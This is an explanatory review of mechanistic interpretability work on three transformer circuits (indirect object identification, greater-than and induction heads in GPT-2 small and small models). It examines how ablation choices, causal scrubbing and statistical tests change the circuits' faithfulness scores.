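# Re-examining three transformer circuits: what survived and what the checking cost

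## What did the original papers claim about the three circuits?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. Researchers often look for a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that they claim produces one behaviour. Between 2021 and 2023 researchers, many of them at Anthropic and Redwood Research, published accounts of three circuits that others have often revisited. One completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The third continues patterns that occurred earlier in the text, so if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, "Dursley" becomes more likely after the next "Mrs".

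The circuits for names and years are in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its weights are fixed, so anyone can re-test a claim from 2022 on the same model. The pattern-continuing circuit was found in smaller models that Anthropic trained itself.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. These scores are called logits, and a standard function turns them into probabilities. Most of the experiments below track the logit difference, which in the sentence about Mary and John is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one.

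Each token position has a long vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer then adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and the layers interact only by reading from it and adding to it. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream at the final token into logits. In the example, the final token is "to", and its stream initially contains no information about either name.

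Attention heads bring the names there. A head forms a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. It "attends" to positions whose keys match the query, giving them large weights. It then takes a value from each position in proportion to its weight and adds the result to the current stream. Separate matrices determine where a head attends (QK, for query-key) and what it moves (OV, for output-value). A head at "to" that attends to "Mary" and copies the name will raise the logit of "Mary".

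The other kind of component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It can transform information already in the stream at that position but cannot move information from an earlier token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so it has 144 heads in total. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

Each component takes as input the sum of what all earlier components added, so it is directly connected to each of them, however many layers lie between. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with the heads and MLPs as nodes and these direct connections as edges.

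### Ablation and patching

To find out whether a component matters, researchers remove it and measure how the logits change. Zero ablation, the crudest method, sets the component's output to zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which worked out the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentence, found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a constant part of the signal. The paper instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of other prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt.

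The choice of those other prompts determines what the ablation removes. Averaging over many sentences like the Mary-and-John one erases which name was repeated but keeps the information that some name was repeated, which helps with the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which they call ABC prompts. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, so that the average never mixed a verb with a conjunction.

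Activation patching runs the model on one prompt while inserting a component's activation from another. Everything downstream then changes too. If a researcher patches head 7.9, later heads, MLPs and logits all shift, and the result does not show which connection carried the effect. Path patching, a method that Wang and colleagues introduced, confines the change to chosen routes. To measure the direct effect of head 9.9 on the logits, they proceeded like this:

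1. Run the model on the Mary-and-John sentence and on the matching ABC sentence, and store all activations.
2. Run it on the Mary-and-John sentence again with every head held at its stored value, except head 9.9, which takes its value from the ABC sentence. The MLPs recompute freely.
3. Save what the receiver would now contain. Here the receiver is the residual stream just before the logits.
4. Run the Mary-and-John sentence a last time with the saved value inserted at the receiver, and compare the logit difference with the original one.

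The receiver can also be another head's query, key or value, so researchers can trace backwards through the network one connection at a time. This version blocks only routes through other heads, so a route through MLPs still counts as direct. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) treats the MLPs as nodes too, which was necessary because they perform much of the computation in its task.

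### Indirect object identification

In the running example, Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

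The task can be solved by finding all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out these three steps.

| Class | Heads | Acts at, and attends to | Claimed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", to the first "John" | Mark "went" as the token after "John" |
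| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John", to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John", to "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to", to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to", to "Mary" | Copy the name into the output |
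| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to", to "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to", to various names | Take over when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked back. They path-patched each head's direct route to the output and found that patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply cut the logit difference. These heads put 59% of their attention on the indirect object on average, and the more strongly they attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction of its logit (a correlation above 0.81). To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's OV matrix and measured how often the same name came out among the top five tokens. It did in over 95% of cases, against under 20% for an average head. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the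 logit difference instead. These two heads attend to names in the same way but lower the names' logits, which the researchers speculate is a hedge against confident mistakes.

Something has to turn the name movers towards "Mary". Patching the routes into their queries led to four S-inhibition heads (S for subject), and with all four patched, some attention moved back to the first "John". Their output carries two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the signals with altered prompts that inverted or randomised one at a time, and found that the logit difference came out at roughly

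2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok

with a mean error of 7% of the normal value. Here S_pos is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and S_tok is 1, 0 or −1 for the original name, a random name or the swapped name. Position thus counts for more than twice as much as the name itself.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and output information about the position of the first, so other heads must have put that information there. Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found the duplicate token and induction heads. Replacing the outputs of these newly found heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions gave at least 88% of the drop seen from patching the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences with different names in the same positions gave under 8%. The researchers found the previous token heads last, by patching paths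 into the induction heads' keys at "went". As a separate check, they ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, where grammar is no help. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest for the induction pattern. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less distinct attention patterns, and the researchers labelled them "fuzzy" members of their classes.

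Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To check that they had not missed any copies, they ablated all three name movers together, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They kept the eight heads with the largest effect after the ablation (above a threshold of 2%, which they call arbitrary). Only four of these resemble name movers when nothing is ablated. They guessed that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test this.

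#### How well the circuit did on its own tests

Wang and colleagues set three criteria. F is the average logit difference, M is the whole model, and C is the circuit with everything outside it mean-ablated.

A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56, though later researchers changed this figure considerably by measuring it differently. High faithfulness is easy to get. A naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three fuzzy heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. That is closer than the paper's proposed circuit, so faithfulness alone would favor the naive one.

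The completeness criterion is meant to catch what such a list leaves out. If a model runs two identical mechanisms in parallel and either one suffices, a circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. A complete circuit should therefore still match the model when the same heads are removed from both, so for every subset K of the circuit, the difference between F(C) and F(M), each with K removed, should be small. There are far too many subsets to test them all, so the researchers tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. The differences were small, and the naive circuit did visibly worse. They then used a greedy search to choose K head by head to make the difference large. It reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's whole logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence), and the naive circuit scored about as badly. The search returned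 sets such as 2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7, which mix three classes of heads with no obvious explanation. By the paper's own test, the list of heads is incomplete, and nobody could say what it was missing.

A circuit meets the minimality criterion if, for each head, there is some set K such that removing the head after removing K changes the score. All 26 heads passed, each with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because the researchers were free to choose K. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 reach 1% only after the name movers and the negative heads are ablated, and they then change the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

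Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction of their account. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, so that both names occurred twice. The model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of these prompts, against 0.7% normally, and the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence for the second step of the algorithm. It is weaker evidence for the role of the 26 heads, since any mechanism that looks for duplicates would have trouble with the same prompts, and the researchers concede that someone could have found the examples without the circuit. They also noticed that on these prompts the S-inhibition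 heads attend to the second "Mary" as well, which their analysis does not cover.

#### What they left unchecked

Wang and colleagues list several checks that they skipped for lack of time. They did not test whether the duplicate token heads' QK matrix detects matching tokens, or whether their OV matrix copies information about position. For the induction heads, they omitted a parameter-level analysis of copying and of the link to the previous token heads. This link matters more than usual because induction heads predicted the next token in earlier work but provide a position signal in the IOI circuit, and how they do so remained an open question.

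The circuit's lack of MLPs is a bigger gap. Every test of the circuit left the model's MLPs intact. Ablating any one MLP except the first had little effect, but ablating all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model then preferred "John". The 26 heads therefore produce the behaviour with the help of MLPs whose contribution the paper does not explain.

### Greater-than

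The year task uses the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", with 120 nouns that can have a duration (war, dynasty, pilgrimage), centuries from 11 to 17 and start years YY from 02 to 98. Hanna and colleagues excluded years such as 1700, which GPT-2 encodes as one token, because the model never meets "17" followed by "00" in normal text. With p(y) for the probability of the two-digit ending y, their main score is

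probability difference = (sum of p(y) for y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for y ≤ YY)

The first score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" would also score well, so the paper added a second score, the probability of the year just after YY minus that of the year just before it. This came to 6.0%, which shows that the output depends on the start year.

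For patching, they used the same prompts but changed the last two digits of the start year to "01", as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component given this input promotes every year above 01, including the wrong years 02 to 32, so the error is easy to see if the component matters.

Hanna and colleagues again searched backwards from the logits. The last four MLPs in the model, 8 to 11, had the largest direct effects, together with one attention head, 9.1. MLPs cannot read the start year from its position earlier in the sentence, so some heads must carry it forward. Patching the routes into the MLPs brought the number of heads to seven, in layers 5 to 9. Hanna and colleagues then used the logit lens, which reads each component's output through the unembedding matrix, to see which tokens it promotes. The heads attend to the start year and promote that same year above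 every other token. MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years above it, and MLP 11 promotes roughly the next fifty, which would limit the predicted length of the war. MLP 8 acts mostly through the later MLPs. Patching those routes reduces performance by 39%, compared with 14% for its direct route to the logits.

They also looked inside MLP 10 and could patch most of its 3,072 neurons with almost no effect. No single neuron could compute greater-than, because a neuron can only scale one fixed pattern of logits up or down, and the right pattern changes with the start year. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

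To score the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the "01" input to every connection outside it. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original (72.7 over 81.7 is nearer 89.0%). When they instead gave the "01" input to the circuit and normal input to everything outside it, the score dropped to −36.6%. The 89.5% can't be compared directly with the IOI circuit's 87%, because the first is a share of a probability difference after resample ablation of edges and the second is a share of a logit difference after mean ablation of heads. The main greater-than circuit begins in the middle of the model, at the seven heads. A fuller version that starts from the input tokens, with MLPs 0 to 3 and three layer 0 heads added, scored 71.5%, although the queries of the later heads still received normal input.

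How the MLPs compare two numbers is less clear. The vectors they receive are ordered by start year, but causal tests gave little evidence that the MLPs use this order. Removing the dimensions that show the order hardly changed performance, and erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output only lowered the score from 81.7% to 64.7%. The circuit might compute with ordered numbers, or the MLPs might act as a lookup table, having memorised the later years for each start year. Hanna and colleagues placed it somewhere between the two.

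The researchers also tested the circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on a prompt about a price range. On a bare list of rising years it recovered 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when they added MLP 7 and two more heads. The model itself failed on some prompts. When the start and end were in the wrong order ("ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17"), it still predicted later years, using the same circuit. On "17YY is smaller than 17", where greater-than is the right operation, it repeated YY and used entirely different components.

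### Induction

The induction account is the oldest of the three and has the simplest mechanism. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In the two-layer model, they found pairs of heads that continue repeated text. In the Mary-and-John sentence, a previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the residual stream at "went" contains a record of "John". At the second "John", an induction head in the second layer forms a query for "John", finds the matching key at "went", attends there and raises the logit of "went". That continuation is wrong in this sentence but usually right in text that repeats itself. The mechanism needs two layers because the induction head's keys depend on the previous-token head's output (Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition), and one-layer models do not develop it.

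Much of the evidence came from the weights. Roughly speaking, if a matrix from tokens to tokens has positive eigenvalues, groups of tokens raise their own scores, which both matching and copying require. All the induction heads scored near the extreme for both. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the heads also attended where the theory predicted. The researchers later corrected one diagram because a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. The correction showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to several recent tokens, but the route through the previous-token head remained.

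A few months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed something much broader in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, and they measured it as the loss (prediction error) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. Because they could not trace the weights in models with MLPs, they redefined induction heads by behaviour rather than mechanism. A head now qualified if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised the logit of the token it attended to.

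Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, and its strength depends on the size of the model. In small models without MLPs, the evidence is causal, because removing induction heads at test time eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the same ablations showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. But the researchers rated the evidence that induction heads account for most of it as only medium, because heads and MLPs in combination could also produce it. They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning they had lacked, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training.

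Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so their evidence there was mostly correlational. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads form abruptly, and in the same window the in-context learning score goes from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), where it stays. The coincidence is striking across dozens of models, but they point out that both changes could have a common cause, such as the model first learning to combine layers. They also saved only about 15 snapshots of each large model, which makes a coincidence in time less surprising. They added three example heads from a 40-layer model that pass the copying test and also match looser patterns, including one that follows a sentence across English, French and German. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy,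 but they are little evidence of what share of in-context learning the heads account for. For large models, the claim that induction heads account for "most" in-context learning was an extrapolation from small models.

### Five kinds of claim

The papers make claims of five kinds: which components matter, what each of them does, what algorithm they form, whether the list is complete, and whether the account generalises. Evidence for one kind is not evidence for the others, so a re-examination can overturn one claim about a circuit without overturning the rest. Ablation can show that head 9.9 matters without showing that it copies names. The adversarial prompts support the idea that GPT-2 small discards repeated names, and would do so even if half the listed heads were wrong. The 13-head circuit shows that a good score does not establish which heads belong.

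| Kind of claim | IOI (2022) | Greater-than (2023) | Induction (2021 and 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which components matter | 26 heads | Seven heads and MLPs 8–11 | A previous-token head paired with an induction head |
| What each does | Seven jobs, some with checks omitted | Heads deliver the start year; MLPs promote later years | One head marks the preceding token; the other matches and copies |
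| What algorithm they form | Find the names, drop the repeated one, output the rest | Undecided between comparison and lookup | Find the earlier occurrence, output what followed it |
| Whether the list is complete | No: differences of up to 3.09, and MLPs unexplained | Mostly sufficient; no test on damaged versions | Nearly, in small attention-only models; open for the rest |
| Whether it generalises | One family of templates, and a brief look at GPT-2 medium that suggested more complex behaviour | To some related prompts, with wrong activations on others | To most in-context learning at any size, with causal evidence in small models only |

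## Does the score of the IOI circuit hold when the measurement changes?

The IOI circuit's best-known score is 87%, the share of GPT-2 small's logit difference that remained when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit. They replaced the output of whole heads with averages over about seven ABC prompts per template and left every MLP alone. The circuit's heads kept their real output only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. To get the percentage, they divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's. Other researchers have since changed each of these conditions, and scores for the same circuit have ranged from 22% to well over 100%.

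### Scoring edges instead of heads

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, re-scored the circuit as a side task while evaluating ACDC, their algorithm for removing unneeded edges. For this evaluation, they needed the hand-found circuit as a list of edges. The original diagram only has arrows between classes of heads, so they connected every head in one class to every head in the next and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. This gave 1,041 edges out of about 33,000. All remaining edges carried their activations from an ABC prompt.

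With only those edges intact, the logit difference was 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. The 4.11 differs from the earlier 3.56 because they used 50 prompts from a single template. The drop from 87% to 79% is small, given that they changed the unit, the replacement values and the token positions together.

They also reported a KL divergence of 0.44. KL divergence compares the circuit's probabilities with the model's over the whole vocabulary, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Assuming the usual unit, nats, 0.44 means that on average the circuit gives a token about 64% of the probability that the model gives it (using a geometric mean weighted by the model's probabilities). So the circuit keeps most of the gap between "Mary" and "John" but matches the model less closely over the whole vocabulary.

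Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence because a subgraph can exceed the full model's logit difference. When they ran an early version of ACDC that maximised logit difference, the shrinking subgraph's score rose and fell between 1.5 and 5.0, while the full model's was about 3.55. A subgraph that scores 5.0 favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does, so it is a poor copy of GPT-2.

### Causal scrubbing

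Mean ablation tests whether the model can perform the task without the parts outside the circuit. It gives little evidence about whether the parts inside do what the researchers claim, or whether information travels along the claimed routes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that tests all three claims together.

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a small graph of human-readable steps and matches each step to a part of the model. If the hypothesis is right, many activations are interchangeable between inputs. In Redwood's toy example, a model receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and node D combines the answers, while node C and the third number are irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3,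 so A's activation on one should be able to replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows:

1. Draw an input and start at the model's output.
2. For each important part that feeds the current node, draw a new random input that agrees with the old one on the feature this part supposedly computes. Then treat that part in the same way, with the new input.
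3. For the unimportant parts, draw any random input and use their activations on it.
4. Compute the node from these borrowed activations, carry on to the output, and average the performance over many such runs.

One run can combine activations from dozens of inputs, up to 51 in Redwood's test of a model that checks whether parentheses balance. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay the same.

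This is harsher than mean ablation for two reasons, the first of which is the replacement value. An average over many ABC prompts blurs the names together, but an activation from a single prompt carries that prompt's names and can push the output towards a particular wrong answer. Redwood Research chose resampling to test whether a component carries no relevant information, because an activation from another input removes that information while keeping the component otherwise normal. A mean or a zero may be a value that the model never produces, and it also removes variation that could have interfered with the circuit.

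On the IOI task, the measured damage from ablating a component depends heavily on the replacement value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compared replacement values for single heads and MLPs against the constant that does the least damage. For the median component, this constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zeros. Roughly, then, resampling did nearly twice as much damage as the mean, and zeros three times as much. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even the part of causal scrubbing that mean ablation approximates was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation itself. The paper still used mean ablation, partly because it led to more complete circuits than activation patching did.

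The other difference is that causal scrubbing follows paths, so it blocks routes that the claimed circuit doesn't include. When researchers ablate by node, an intact head sends its output to every later component. For example, a name mover at "to" can directly read the correct output of the induction heads at the second "John", although in the claimed circuit this information has to pass through the S-inhibition heads.

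One member of the IOI team applied the method to the circuit, using 100 prompts. He replaced activations on paths outside the hypothesis with those from prompts that had the same template and random names. His first experiment allowed MLPs on every path and scrubbed all heads outside the circuit, separating queries, keys, values and positions as in the published diagram. The logit difference was 1.85, or 50% ± 57 of the original. His second experiment placed more limits on the MLPs. The name movers' keys and values could get information about the names only through the first MLP, most other paths through MLPs were allowed only on the way into the circuit, and the circuit's heads had to communicate directly. The logit difference was then 22% ± 64 of the original.

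The figures after ± are standard deviations across prompts, not the uncertainty of the mean. With 100 prompts, the mean is accurate to about six points, so the fall from 87% to 50% isn't noise. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these means and standard deviations imply that the scrubbed model preferred the wrong name on about one prompt in five in the first experiment and more than one in three in the second.

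He said he wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, but that many other paths also matter and nobody has a short description of them. He suspected that different names trigger different structures inside the model, which would explain the spread. The results lowered his opinion of the explanation, but not enough for him to strongly question the paper's claims.

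That seems fair for the claim that these heads matter. It is generous if "the claims" include how the heads pass information to one another, because the stricter experiment, which tests this most directly, kept only a fifth of the effect. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the IOI paper and causal scrubbing, later called the IOI results "mediocre". But it is uncertain what the percentages mean. A few months after causal scrubbing was released, one of its creators wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew. A score of 95% would have persuaded him that an explanation was basically correct, but for lower scores he could not tell whether it was partly right or too incomplete to be useful.

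Causal scrubbing can also give a hypothesis too high a score. Redwood Research's own example is the negative name movers, which hurt performance on the IOI task. If a hypothesis leaves them out, scrubbing removes their harmful effect and the score goes up.

### Six choices in every ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, made the measurement itself their subject. They found that an ablation test of a circuit involves six choices:

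| Choice | Options | IOI paper | ACDC paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or sparse features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes | Edges |
| Value | Zero, noise, mean or resample | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or only specific ones | Specific | All |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore a corrupted one | Damage | Damage |
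| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

They compared seven papers, including the one on greater-than, and no two had made the same six choices. One of those choices, direction, affects whether information can leave the circuit. If a researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's activations from the normal one, the restored information can reach the output through edges outside the circuit. If the researcher instead runs the normal prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit, the information has to stay inside.

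For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues varied three of the choices, and each made a difference:

- Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions in the circuit.

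Some of the combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means that the ablated model prefers the wrong name. The scores of two other published circuits, one that completes Python documentation and one that recalls which sport an athlete plays, were similarly sensitive to the measurement.

The score also depends on the order of the names in the prompt. Half of the templates use the order ABBA, as in the Mary-and-John sentence when the answer "Mary" is counted as the last name. The other half use BABA, which starts with "When John and Mary". Under the same ablation as in the original paper, the circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts.

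The score also rose when Miller and colleagues averaged over more ABC prompts. In a forum post also titled *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, they reported that they needed only about four prompts to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of particular names and so pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. This would also explain why resample ablation is harsher, since it amounts to an average over a single prompt. If so, part of the missing 13% came from the small reference set rather than the circuit.

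#### Scores above 100%

The circuit in the IOI paper is a set of connections between heads at specific token positions, so the test closest to the paper's claim is an edge ablation that distinguishes between positions. In that test, the circuit's median score across prompts was well above 100%.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the model, so a score of 150% is as far off as a score of 50%. On the median prompt, the circuit alone produces a larger logit difference in favor of "Mary" than GPT-2 small does, so something that the ablation removed must normally reduce this difference. The circuit already contains the negative name movers, so they evidently do not account for all of the reduction. An explanation of how GPT-2 small arrives at its actual logit difference would need to include whatever else reduces it.

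#### The order of averaging

Miller and colleagues also noticed that the score depends on when one takes the average. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided. Dividing for each prompt first and then averaging the percentages gives a substantially higher score. Three invented prompts show why:

| | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 80% |
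| Prompt 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Prompt 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 3.17 | 2.73 | 120% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.73 / 3.17, or 86%, while the average of the ratios is 120%. Prompt 3 has little effect on the ratio of the averages because its logit differences are small, but it has a third of the weight in the average of the ratios. If the model's logit difference on prompt 3 were 0.01, its ratio would be 10,000% and the average of the ratios almost 3,400%, but the ratio of the averages would rise only to 91%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with ratios in the tens of thousands of percent.

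The ratio of averages is more stable, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the example, it doesn't show that the circuit falls short on two prompts and overshoots on the third. Both formulas are still in use. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) averages the ratios, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the ratio of averages. Both papers also subtract the score of the fully ablated model, so 0% means the circuit does no better than that model. Wang and colleagues did not do this, so their 87% is on a slightly different scale from most recent scores.

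#### The spread across prompts

Even with the method fixed, the circuit's score varies widely from prompt to prompt. Under node ablation, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance, because otherwise very high and very low scores may partly cancel out in the average. I know of no choice of ablation that would excuse this variation, since the ablation stays the same and only the names and sentences change.

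### A model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the correct circuit in GPT-2, so a low score could mean that either the circuit or the test is bad. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from programs instead of training. One, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

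The model uses only one MLP, in the first layer, and one attention head, in the second. The head receives input from the MLP and directly from the input tokens. According to the program, the head uses this direct edge only to get the position of each token. Does the edge belong to the circuit?

Resample ablation replaces the edge's activation with one from another input. This does not change the output, because the edge carries token positions, which are the same in every input. Zero ablation deletes the positions, so the edge is essential under that method. Conmy and colleagues included the edge in their reference circuit but tested their three algorithms with resample ablation, and none fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the reference circuit that fits resample ablation, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

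Both circuits are correct, but they perform different tasks. With zero ablation, the circuit has to work out where each token is. With resampling, it is given this information and only has to compute the proportion. The IOI circuit's task also depends on the ablation method. Averages over ABC prompts preserve the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. A zero-ablation circuit would also have to include the components that recognise that a name is needed. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts used to compute the mean. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that averages over general web text would behave much like zeros here, and Miller and colleagues agreed.

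### Statistical tests of the three circuits

A score of 87% or 79% also lacks a reference point. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tried to supply one in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, using statistical tests on several circuits, including all three discussed here. They followed the ACDC paper's set-up and ablated edges, using replacement values from a corrupted prompt for IOI and greater-than, and zeros for induction. The induction circuit is one that ACDC found in a two-layer model, and the greater-than circuit is the ACDC paper's simplified version.

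Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the reverse. They allowed anything between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- **Independence:** after removal of the circuit, the performance of the rest should have no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, they added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from those.

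Two more lenient tests compare the circuit with random subgraphs.

| Test | IOI | Greater-than | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Failed: better than the model on 24% of inputs | Failed: 7% | Failed: 3% |
| Independence | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Minimality | Failed: about 20% of edges removable | Failed: about 50% removable | Passed |
| More faithful than random subgraphs | Yes, even at 90% of the model's size | Yes, even at 90% | Yes, at 30% |
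| Removal does more damage than removing a random subgraph of equal size | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Induction does best, but its pass on independence is weaker evidence than it seems. A circuit passes equivalence or independence when the test finds no significant deviation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real deviation. The measured dependence rounded to 0.001 for both induction and IOI, yet induction passed and IOI failed. The lower mark of 30% in the comparison with random subgraphs is not a defect, because in a small model a large random subgraph is likely to contain the whole circuit and so be just as faithful.

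The minimality result can be consistent with the IOI paper, in which all 26 heads passed, because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested heads and could choose which other heads to remove first, while Shi and colleagues tested edges in the intact circuit. A head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not, particularly when the edge list connects every head in one class to every head in the next. When Shi and colleagues removed IOI edges one after another, faithfulness went up and down instead of falling steadily, which they attribute to complications such as the negative heads.

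The last row of the table deserves caution. For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that removal alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

Comparing a circuit with random subgraphs is a sound test but an easy one to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. Shi and colleagues' version uses random subgraphs with 90% of the model's edges. These are harder to outperform, and the IOI circuit's success against them is good evidence that the circuit contains important connections.

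### A wrong circuit or a misread score

The measurements so far, together with one from 2026, come out as follows:

| Measurement | What was replaced, and with what | Result for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Heads outside the circuit; mean over ABC prompts | 87% |
| Causal scrubbing, MLPs free | Paths through other heads; resampled | 50% ± 57 |
| Causal scrubbing, stricter | Most other paths too; resampled | 22% ± 64 |
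| Conmy and colleagues | All but 1,041 edges; ABC prompt | 79%; KL divergence 0.44 |
| Miller and colleagues | Edges outside the circuit, respecting positions | Median well above 100% |
| Shi and colleagues | Edges outside the circuit; corrupted prompt | Above the model on 24% of prompts |
| *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) | Everything outside the circuit; mean | 96%, but only 15% of the model's errors |

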